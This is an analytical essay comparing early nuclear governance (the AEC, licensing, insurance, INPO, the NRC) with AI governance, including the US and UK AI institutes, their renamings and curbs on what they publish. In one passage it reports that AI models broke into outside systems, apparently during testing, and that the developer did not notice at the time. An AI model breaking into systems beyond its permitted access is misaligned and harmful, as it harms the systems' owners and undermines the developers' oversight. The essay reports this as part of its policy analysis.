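The table shows the months since Hiroshima and ChatGPT and the number of doublings in the same period. The nuclear columns count doublings from the Trinity yield and from the 1945 stockpile, which was two bombs with a combined yield of 0.04 megatons. The stockpile figures are annual. The AI column divides the months by 4.5 to get doublings.

| Milestone | Nuclear: months | Largest US test | US warheads | US megatonnage | AI: months | AI time horizon |
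|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First law | 11 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 8 (China); 20 (EU) | 1.8; 4.4 |
| Power to inspect across many countries | 143 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 18.7 | 44 | 9.8 |
| First agreed cap on capability | 321 | 9.5 | 13.9 (1967 peak) | 17.7 | None after 48 | 10.7 so far |

In the nuclear record, the example of a cap is SALT I, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers in 1972. No law or treaty limits the capabilities of AI models. The American export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 restricted only who could use them.

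By every measure, the United States passed its first nuclear law, the Atomic Energy Act, faster than the EU passed its first AI law. The difference was nine months by the calendar. The United States was still faster even if AI capability doubled only every seven months, its average rate after 2019, because the EU's law would then have come 2.9 doublings after ChatGPT, more than preceded the American law. Whether China was faster than the United States depends on the measure. China's AI rules came three months sooner after the start event than the Atomic Energy Act did, but they followed about as many doublings as the Act if nuclear growth is measured by stockpile, and more if it is measured by yield.

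Measuring by growth in capability instead of calendar years changes the comparison most for international inspection. In calendar years, the EU was more than eight years quicker than the governments that founded the IAEA, and this was the only large advantage for AI that held for every matched start event. In doublings of yield, the two are about level. AI has a small lead in doublings of warhead numbers, well within the uncertainty of METR's figures, and a large lead only in doublings of megatons. If AI's doubling time were as slow as seven months, AI would have gone through 6.3 doublings and would lead on all three measures, but it has grown faster than that since GPT-4 by every AI measure above.

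On all of these measures, governments in both fields were far behind by the time they could inspect across borders. Even 6.3 doublings is an almost eightyfold increase. Governments also fell behind on smaller, quicker steps. Britain founded its institute only 11 months after ChatGPT's release, but at the average pace since GPT-4, the time horizon would have grown about fivefold in that time.

The time left to agree on a limit on AI capability looks long in calendar years and short in doublings. Department of Energy figures put the American stockpile at 28,133 weapons in 1963, the year of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and it was never much larger. The warhead count therefore came nowhere near doubling in the nearly nine years between that treaty and SALT I. Governments can't count on a similar pause in AI. They would match SALT I in calendar years if they agreed on a first cap in August 2049.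 To match it in doublings, with warheads as the nuclear measure and AI capability growing at its pace since GPT-4, they would have to agree on one by early 2028.

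## State-owned atoms and privately built AI

The United States passed its first nuclear law sooner than the EU passed its first AI law, whether the time is measured in months or in doublings. Ownership explains much of the difference. In 1946 the US government already owned the bombs, factories and laboratories, so Congress only had to decide which officials should run them. European legislators had to write rules for private companies that owned the technology being regulated.

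### The monopoly of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the government's monopoly almost complete. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced later. Private owners received compensation, and after sixty days nobody could lawfully possess the material without the AEC's permission. The AEC also owned every plant that produced it, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.

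Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but a mining company needed a licence to sell more than trivial amounts, and the AEC could requisition ore if it paid compensation. AEC staff could inspect a deposit without the owner's consent. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making bomb material or weapons. Anyone who invented something useful for either purpose had to describe it to the AEC, usually within sixty days.

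The act also created a class of secrets called "restricted data". It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. The definition had no exception for facts that a private scientist discovered without government help. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the act was the first American statute to set up a programme to restrict information.

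### What an owner does not have to ask for

An overseer needs information about the technology, staff who understand it, money, and the power to say no. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gained all four on 1 January 1947 because it took ownership of the country's nuclear program that day.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the Manhattan Project's drawings, data and patents along with its buildings. Private contractors such as Union Carbide still ran many of the plants, but their contracts had to require them to report to the AEC, accept frequent inspections and follow its safety rules. The AEC could also stop a plant by ordering its contractor to stop. According to the Nuclear Museum, thousands of soldiers, government workers and contractors' employees moved to the AEC. In a message quoted by the Y-12 National Security Complex, one of the project's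 former sites, David Lilienthal promised the project's employees that they would keep their grade and salary. Congress was already paying for the project, so the AEC did not have to justify a new budget from scratch.

The five commissioners first met on 13 November 1946 and took over the whole enterprise within seven weeks. The sixteen months from Hiroshima to the AEC's takeover therefore included a long political argument and a short change of management, but no time spent winning authority over unwilling outsiders.

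A regulator of private AI companies has to obtain information, access to models, staff and compliance separately. The EU's AI Office could not demand information until 63 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The American and British institutes still see unreleased models only with the companies' consent. All three bodies compete with the companies for staff, and a company can challenge a regulator's orders in court.

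AI companies have far more money than the government safety institutes. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of the US institute's $10 million yearly budget about every 80 minutes, and of the British institute's larger budget about every eight hours.

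These ratios somewhat exaggerate the problem, since an inspector doesn't need as much money as the firm it inspects. Expertise matters more. In 1947 the AEC's own laboratories employed most of the Americans who knew how to make plutonium, but AI expertise is mostly in private companies, and the AI Office's whole safety unit has just over 40 people in 2026.

Governments would also find it hard to solve this problem by building their own systems. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, noted that the department had traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD had announced new AI chips every year.

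### Private reactors after 1954

In August 1954 the US Congress let private companies own and operate nuclear reactors. For regulators who face private companies, the system that followed is a better baseline than the government monopoly of 1946. Sam Altman seems to have had this later system in mind as well as the IAEA, since he suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

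*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the AEC licensed these reactors. A company first applied for a construction permit with an analysis of the plant's safety. AEC staff reviewed the application, as did an independent committee of outside experts, and the commissioners decided. At this stage the company had to offer only "reasonable assurance" that it could run the plant without undue risk. The AEC then checked the finished plant before the company could load fuel.

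The AEC judged each application separately because nobody had enough experience with power reactors to write general standards. Regulators of frontier AI have the same difficulty. But the AEC could refuse permission before a reactor was built and again before it was used, whereas a company can train a model and release it in the EU or the United States without permission.

The government loosened its secrecy about nuclear power more slowly than its ownership. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved an experimental reactor about thirty miles from Detroit, although its expert committee had reported that the committee didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the committee's report. Senator Clinton Anderson then proposed that the AEC publish such reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application.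 The AEC disliked both ideas but accepted them in 1957 because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill that it badly wanted.

### Insurance and the industry's own inspectors

That bill was the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, far more than they offered any other American industry but too little for a serious accident near a city. General Electric told Congress that without government insurance it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois. Consolidated Edison was willing to finish its Indian Point plant near New York but not to load the fuel.

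Congress passed the act in August 1957 and added $500 million of government cover for each accident. Together the two sums capped liability, though Congress could vote more. Walker and Wellock write that Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage. The bargain still shows that a government can get concessions from companies that need something from it. In exchange for the utilities' limited liability, outsiders obtained hearings and access to the experts' reports.

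Companies now carry much more of the risk themselves. Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* explains that owners of large plants must hold private insurance and join an industry plan with deferred premiums. If an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers, the owners of the other plants must contribute.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the owners of nuclear plants saw how much they depended on one another. American support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. A presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, concluded that obeying government rules was not enough for safety and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards,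 as Pate recalls in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect its members' plants.

INPO membership is legally voluntary, but the nuclear commentator Devanney argues that it is close to compulsory in practice because a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. He also credits the shared liability under Price-Anderson with pushing the owners to act. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and that the NRC's chair credits it with today's high levels of safety. The evidence for INPO's own effect is weaker than this praise suggests, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and the two effects are hard to separate. Several companies developing new reactors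 are now reluctant to join.

Bhardwaj proposes something similar for AI, with rival companies evaluating each other's models before release. He cites Elon Musk's suggestion of peer review and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body modelled on the one that American stockbrokers run. He concedes that such a body could turn into a cartel or a public relations exercise unless governments back it. AI developers also have no common insurance pool, so an accident at one would hurt the others only by damaging their reputations and perhaps bringing stricter laws. If Devanney is right about why INPO works, an AI version would lack its main source of discipline.

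### The comparison counted from 1954

The next table shows completed months, counted from the 1954 act for private nuclear power and from ChatGPT's release for AI. The radiation rules took effect at some point in 1957, so their figure is a range.

| Milestone | Private nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to license or stop a private operator | 0 | 8 (China); 44 (EU) |
| First detailed safety duties in force | 28–40 | 8 (China); 32 (EU) |
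| Special law on liability for accidents | 35 | None after 48 |
| Industry body that inspects its members | 303 | None after 48 |

The new start date makes nuclear governance look even faster at gaining the power to license, because Congress admitted the companies and imposed licensing in the same act. Nobody could enter the nuclear business before the government had written the terms, whereas AI companies were already selling products when legislators began working on AI.

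Most of nuclear power's lead over AI disappears when only the rules are compared. The AEC issued draft radiation standards in 1955 and brought them into force in 1957, about as long after the start event as the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Once private companies were involved, both American and European officials needed two to three years to produce working rules. The nuclear industry didn't set up its own inspectors until 25 years after the start event, following an accident.

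Even a comparison that starts in 1954 makes the AEC look better than it should, because the nuclear industry was not yet fully private. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept all nuclear fuel that could sustain a chain reaction under government ownership. A utility could own its reactor but had to borrow the enriched uranium, so the AEC still controlled the fuel that every plant needed. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964 and added a clause, reproduced by CustomsMobile, clarifying that this did not reduce the government's power to regulate it. The AEC therefore had ten years as both owner and regulator of the fuel before it had to rely on regulation alone, whereas no AI regulator owns the chips that AI developers use.

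The companies also behaved differently. Utilities in the 1950s doubted that nuclear power would pay, so the AEC offered research, subsidies and free use of fuel to attract them. By 1962 the country had only 14 power reactors running or under construction. With so few cases, the licensing office could examine each one at length. The owners of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts applied for a construction permit in 1956, built the plant, and received an operating licence in 1960. At its pace since GPT-4, the AI time horizon would double more than ten times in those four years.

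The main argument against treating civil nuclear power as a close match for AI is that the nuclear industry moved slowly, which is why licensing worked at first. Licensing itself later became slower. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire applied in 1973 and got its operating licence in 1990. Horowitz and Kahn's objection in AI Frontiers also applies, since a general-purpose model does thousands of jobs anywhere, while a reactor does one job at one site. The argument for the match is narrower but sound. In both cases, unlike in the wartime bomb project, officials must judge a technology that private firms build, with little operating experience to go on.

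### How private development can speed things up

Private ownership can also help governance. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) points out that governments hid nuclear development during the war, while people could discuss the dangers of AI openly. ChatGPT also gave legislators a working example to debate, whereas Bohr and Szilard had to make their case privately to a few officials.

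Competing companies can also expose one another's problems. Daalder writes in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a breach, and found that its own models had broken into outside systems in a similar way. A single state laboratory would have had no rival to learn from, and under a law like the 1946 act, it might have committed a crime by publishing. But Anthropic's discovery also shows how much depends on luck, because the company had not noticed the break-ins when they happened.

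AI workers are freer to speak about risks than AEC employees were. Gibbons describes AI workers asking for regulation and resigning publicly to draw attention to the risks, and California now protects those who report dangers. An AEC employee who revealed restricted data risked ten years in prison if he had reason to believe the disclosure would harm the United States.

Gibbons recounts that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that courts found the department's action unlawful. In that case judges protected a company's safety restriction from the government, but they could equally protect a company from a regulator's safety order.

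Private development seems to speed up the early steps of building safety institutions and slow down the later ones. It brings problems into public view and makes it easy to found an institute with the companies' consent. But it also creates owners with the money and legal standing to resist binding authority. The AEC faced no such owners in 1947.

### Who decides on release

Gibbons makes a more basic objection to private control in her 2026 article. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and many Americans are uneasy about leaving that choice to one person. She argues that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have similar sole authority over the release of models that could eventually help others harm millions. But a president answers to voters, can be impeached, and commands officers who may refuse an illegal order, while the executives answer to investors.

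The parallel is loose, as Gibbons recognises, because a missile kills within half an hour, whereas a model does harm only later, through what people do with it. The executives are also somewhat less free than her account suggests. The American government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the EU can now order a model off its market. But both powers apply after release, and in the United States the company still decides whether to release a model.

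A company's veto over its own models is both the fastest safeguard in AI governance and the least dependable. OpenAI was able to delay its most advanced model in September 2026 without a vote or a hearing, but nobody outside the company could require the delay or stop the company from ending it.

Some developers have asked governments to take over part of the decision. Gibbons cites a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei called for government power to stop the release of risky models, and Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Sceptics can reasonably suspect their motives, since a national law might replace stricter state laws and burden smaller rivals. But the requests weaken the claim that binding rules must wait until the industry agrees. Congress had still passed no such law by December. In 1957 General Electric could threaten to abandon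 its reactor if Congress did not act, but AI developers have made no such threat and continue to build while they ask for rules.

### Safer, or only easier to command

Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, concludes that states should own the most dangerous AI as they own nuclear weapons. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he himself calls outlandish. A reader commented on the essay that nuclear control depended on scarce material and visible factories, and that AI has neither. The EU would also own only one company, while OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on as before.

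The nuclear record offers mixed support for state ownership. State ownership kept bombs out of private hands and made them easier to control from the top. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that under Truman the civilian AEC held almost the entire stockpile, because officials feared that the armed forces might use a weapon too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency on, the military held nearly all of the stockpile but still needed presidential authority to use it.

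Government control does not guarantee safety, however. The 1946 act required the president to decide, at least once a year, how much fissionable material the AEC should produce and whether to give express consent for making weapons. Truman and Eisenhower therefore had the legal power to halt the most dangerous work, as advocates of AI regulation want, but they approved the rapid growth of the stockpile.

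The government's tests also spread radioactive fallout over people living far from the test sites. According to Walker and Wellock, the public debate that followed revealed how little scientists knew about low doses of radiation and led the AEC to tighten its standards. Ownership gave the government the power to limit the danger from the start, but much of the pressure to use that power came from outside the government.

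## When the overseer also promotes

The AEC needed outside pressure to tighten its standards partly because Congress had given it two conflicting duties. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to encourage private companies to take up nuclear power and also to protect the public from their reactors. A body that must both promote a technology and guard against its dangers has a dual mandate.

There was a practical case in 1954 for having the AEC both promote and regulate nuclear power. Hardly anybody outside the AEC and its contractors understood reactors, and there was no industry yet to regulate. But the same five commissioners were responsible for both duties, and for making nuclear weapons, and promotion seemed more urgent because utilities doubted that nuclear power would be profitable. In their history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Walker and Wellock quote Willard Libby,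 a chemist who served as a commissioner, warning in 1955 that unnecessary regulation might kill the new technology at birth.

The AEC's regulators could still be tough. In 1961 the commissioners put them under their own director, separate from the staff who promoted reactors. When Consolidated Edison applied in December 1962 to build a large reactor in Queens, in the middle of New York City, the reviewers had serious doubts, and the company withdrew about a year later. But the regulators had too few people. According to Walker and Wellock, the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent.

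### Two accident studies

In March 1957, while Congress was debating nuclear insurance, the AEC published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the worst accident a large reactor might have. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, more than twelve times the $560 million of cover that Congress and the insurers went on to provide. The researchers thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but they had no reliable way to calculate the odds.

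In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study, because Congress would soon have to renew the insurance law. Utilities were by then ordering much bigger reactors, and the new worst case was about 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman, told Congress in 1965 only that the damage would be no less than in the earlier study and might be substantially more. The AEC released the working papers in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

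The AEC had one respectable reason not to publish, since a death toll without a probability could mislead people. But that was equally true in 1957, when it did publish, and by 1965 it had an industry to protect.

### The hearings on emergency cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core quickly, or the fuel may melt. Engineers had relied on the heavy building around the reactor to contain any release, but in the mid-1960s the AEC's advisers realised that molten fuel from a large reactor might breach it. Safety then depended much more on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale.

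In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor with an electrically heated core. In several tests, most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to settle the question, but the AEC had no better evidence that the cooling systems would work.

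The AEC issued interim standards in June 1971. Opponents of individual plants attacked the standards in licensing hearings, so the AEC held one national hearing on the whole subject. It opened in January 1972, continued into 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Under questioning, some of the AEC's own experts said they doubted the standards. The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260 to 1,204 degrees Celsius).

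Larger tests a few years later suggested that emergency cooling would work better than the critics had feared. So the clearest damage from the dual mandate was to the AEC's credibility. Even where its standards were adequate, people had good reason to suspect it had set them to suit the industry.

### Twenty years from mandate to separation

James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman in August 1971, told nuclear executives that autumn that the agency would act as a referee and leave the industry to fight its own battles. Critics wanted a separate regulator, but according to the NRC's history, they got one partly because President Nixon, during the energy crisis of 1973, asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster.

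On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC. The NRC took over regulation, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion and weapons. The law came twenty years and six weeks after the 1954 act created the dual mandate, and the NRC opened 244 months after that act.

The NRC inherited the AEC's rules and most of its regulatory staff, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. Critics still accused the regulators of being too close to the industry, but Congress no longer required them to promote it.

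### "Safety" drops out of the names

The leading AI bodies have changed their names far more often than their staff or legal position. Critics see the new names as signs of promotional drift, in which an oversight body shifts from guarding against a technology's dangers to helping it grow.

| Date | Body or meeting | New name | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | AI Action Summit | Concrete projects on a wider range of issues |
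| 14 February 2025 | British institute | AI Security Institute | Concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime |
| 3 June 2025 | US institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Free innovators from excessive regulation |
| December 2025 | International Network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Reflect long-term priorities and the pace of AI |
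| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | AI Impact Summit | Move from statements to practical results |
| By 12 October 2026 | US institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Follow a presidential order on terminology |

The summits' titles match their agendas fairly well. All five objectives of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley concerned risk or safety. The next meeting was called just the AI Seoul Summit, and its agenda added innovation and inclusion. In Paris, safety came under "trust in AI", one of five themes, and in New Delhi "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven. J. D. Vance told the Paris audience that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports.

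Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. He wanted it to focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. He said its work would not change, and he also presented the move as part of the government's plan for economic growth.

The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said more bluntly that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and that these would no longer limit innovators. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* nevertheless found the institute's main role much the same. The institute would still write guidance, make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models.

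The second American renaming had even less to do with the institute's work. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes no statute, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now.

For the network, the British announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, did not explain why "safety" had to go. The ten members stayed the same, and Britain became their coordinator. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice in testing, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI is the British institute's abbreviation, which survived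 the change of name.)

After the UK and US dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept it in theirs, and Australia chose it for a new institute in November 2025.

### Whether the names match the work

In Britain, AISI's name changed more than its mandate. In October 2026 its website still gave its aim as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". Its featured research included large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which goes well beyond weapons and hacking.

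The US institute's mandate changed more. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's present duties, which include evaluating "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute is also charged with protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. These last two duties are promotional, so the institute now has a dual mandate too.

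As early as June 2025, Oduro (2025) objected in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the institute had gone from working with academics and civil society to being "industry's primary point of contact". But Oduro, who works at the research group Data & Society, also says it was hard to get bias and discrimination taken seriously under Biden. The institute has always belonged to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business, so some of the tension between oversight and promotion dates from its founding.

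The institute's staff were given new instructions before it was renamed. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* says Wired reported earlier in 2025 that managers had told staff to give priority to reducing "ideological bias" in AI systems and to work that would strengthen America's global position.

The US institute's budget hardly changed when it was renamed. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which ABC News carried on 8 November 2026, gives the budget as $10 million a year. Congress had allowed it up to the same amount in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. According to AP, this is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British budget about $80 million. Transformer's ratio, almost six to one, would make it a little under $60 million. On either figure, the United States, which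 has most of the leading developers, spends far less on testing their models than Britain, which has no developers of comparable size.

The US institute has had repeated staffing problems. In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the institute was a target of the administration's mass dismissals of probationary employees, and that its staff had not been invited to the Paris summit. Most of them were still on probation because the institute was new, and Fortune (2025) said the cuts might end the institute. It survived but could not keep a director. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026 and replaced him with Chris Fall within days. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Fall resigned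 after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

The US AI Safety Institute gained access to more companies' models after "safety" was dropped from its name. It had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and eleven months after the name change it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Musk's companies had stayed out of the institute's earlier work with industry. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. The British institute had a larger budget but could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release.

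### What the US institute still publishes

AP also reported that the US institute had stopped publishing its research. The halt dates back to June 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted the institute. An executive order that month had assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to test models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that some officials thought this duplicated the institute's work. The article predicted that the institute would keep testing but might not tell the public what it found.

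The institute has not stopped publishing entirely, however. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the institute's evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In November NIST's news page listed new guidance from the institute on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The guidance suggests the institute's interests extend beyond the three dangers named in its mandate, since the breaches of summer 2026 happened during tests.

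The evaluation itself looks like competent work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. The British institute tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model and put them four to seven months behind the best closed models. The two institutes' results agree, though they aren't fully independent because the institutes have worked together.

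The US institute's choice of models is more revealing. In late 2024 it published results from tests it ran with the British institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its best-known evaluations since then have been of Chinese models: DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026, and then GLM-5.2. The public can therefore read the American government's criticisms of Chinese models, but it learns about faults in the newest American models mostly from the companies that make them.

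### A move towards the White House

Two former officials told AP, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. CNA, citing The Information, had already reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

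That is a plausible reason. The export controls on two Anthropic models in June had already shown how badly the department and the White House worked together, and testers who are close to the decision-makers may have more influence on what they decide. Some people told AP that the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

Others feared that officials might alter or bury findings that the industry disliked. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and neglecting privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. AP contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

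The White House offices also have the job of promoting AI. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its stated purpose is to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World" in the technology. An official who reported a serious fault in a leading American model would be giving unwelcome news to people whose job is to keep American models ahead.

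### Sharper security work or industrial policy

The new names and mandates may be focusing the work. An institute with $10 million cannot study everything, and both American parties take the dangers of weapons and hacking seriously. When reports of a publishing ban appeared, the senator who objected was a Republican. Budd (2026) asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the institute publish as much as possible. An institute with a broader remit that included bias might not have found a Republican defender or survived the change of president.

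The institute's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, is a good example of narrow work. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI built it with the institute, which chose the subject. Its 600 questions are deliberately ambiguous, in that a chemist might ask them for good or bad reasons, whereas older tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale tested about thirty frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best model got about 67 per cent right. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

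Scale and the institute are keeping the questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the test more reliable, but outsiders have to trust Scale, which sells evaluations. Meta, a developer of frontier models, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025.

The other reading is that the institute is becoming a tool of industrial policy, meaning government action to help a country's own companies. The text of its mandate and the list of models it reports on both support this reading. Even Budd's defence supports it to some extent, since he values the institute for steering American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models and helping the United States keep its lead.

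The evidence leans towards promotional drift in the American case, although it rests partly on anonymous officials and a few months of publications. Security could also explain the institute's silence about American models, since developers give it confidential versions with weakened safeguards and a detailed report could help an attacker. But that risk didn't prevent it from publishing in 2024, and it could release a summary without the dangerous details. If it published a finding that embarrassed a large American developer, the case for drift would look much weaker. There is little sign of drift in Britain so far beyond the language of the 2025 announcement. The British institute still publishes and has kept a broad research programme.

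### The IAEA's two jobs

A dual mandate doesn't always work as it did at the AEC. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) ask what AI governance can learn from the IAEA's dual mandate.

Promoting nuclear technology probably helped the IAEA recruit members. A government with no reactors would have had little reason to join a body that only inspected, but the IAEA also offered training, isotopes for hospitals and help with a research reactor.

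Promotion may also have worked against the IAEA's purpose. Law and Ho cite two statistical studies. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries that received certain kinds of technical help from the IAEA were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) found a similar link for nuclear cooperation agreements between states. It is hard to tell which caused which, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help.

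The IAEA's two duties conflict less in daily work than the AEC's did. An IAEA inspector who finds all of a country's uranium accounted for makes it easier to sell that country a reactor, whereas an AEC official who demanded a better cooling system made the reactor more expensive. AI testing can resemble either case. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, defended the renamed network by arguing that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and a favourable test result does help a developer sell its model. But when the result is bad, the two interests diverge, and an institute that has to promote the industry must decide whether to publish, as the AEC had to in 1965.

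An AI institute has less to offer than the IAEA did, since a large developer can do without its expert testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told AP that the purpose of government testing is unclear if the biggest developers are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

### What an institute without powers can lose

The AEC could refuse to license a reactor, and its critics complained that it was too lenient. The US institute has never had the power to block a model's release, so it can't be lenient in the same sense. Besides its budget and staff, it could lose developers' cooperation and the freedom to report what it finds. Losing that freedom would matter more to the public, because a published report is the only pressure the institute can put on a company that ignores its advice.

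The US institute's lack of a statute also made it quick to change. Lutnick gave it a new name and promotional duties by announcement, nineteen months after its founding, and a later secretary could remove those duties just as easily. Congress had written promotion into the AEC's mandate, and it took another law, twenty years later, to remove it.

Congress may prefer to put review elsewhere. On 10 November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and that developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the NSA missed its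 deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill would give review to an agency with no duty to help AI companies grow, but the Commerce Department would still write the rules.

Secrecy would be a problem there too. The AEC's critics eventually obtained the unpublished accident figures and could question its experts at public hearings. The US institute holds no such hearings, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts classified test results and companies' trade secrets.

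## One country first, or many at once

The American institute says little about American models, so people who want to know those models' faults have to look to institutes abroad. They can do so because governments in many countries built such institutes within a few years. This seems to be one advantage of AI governance over nuclear governance, but the early dates of nuclear institutions don't fit the usual account that they spread outwards from the United States.

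### Builders before regulators

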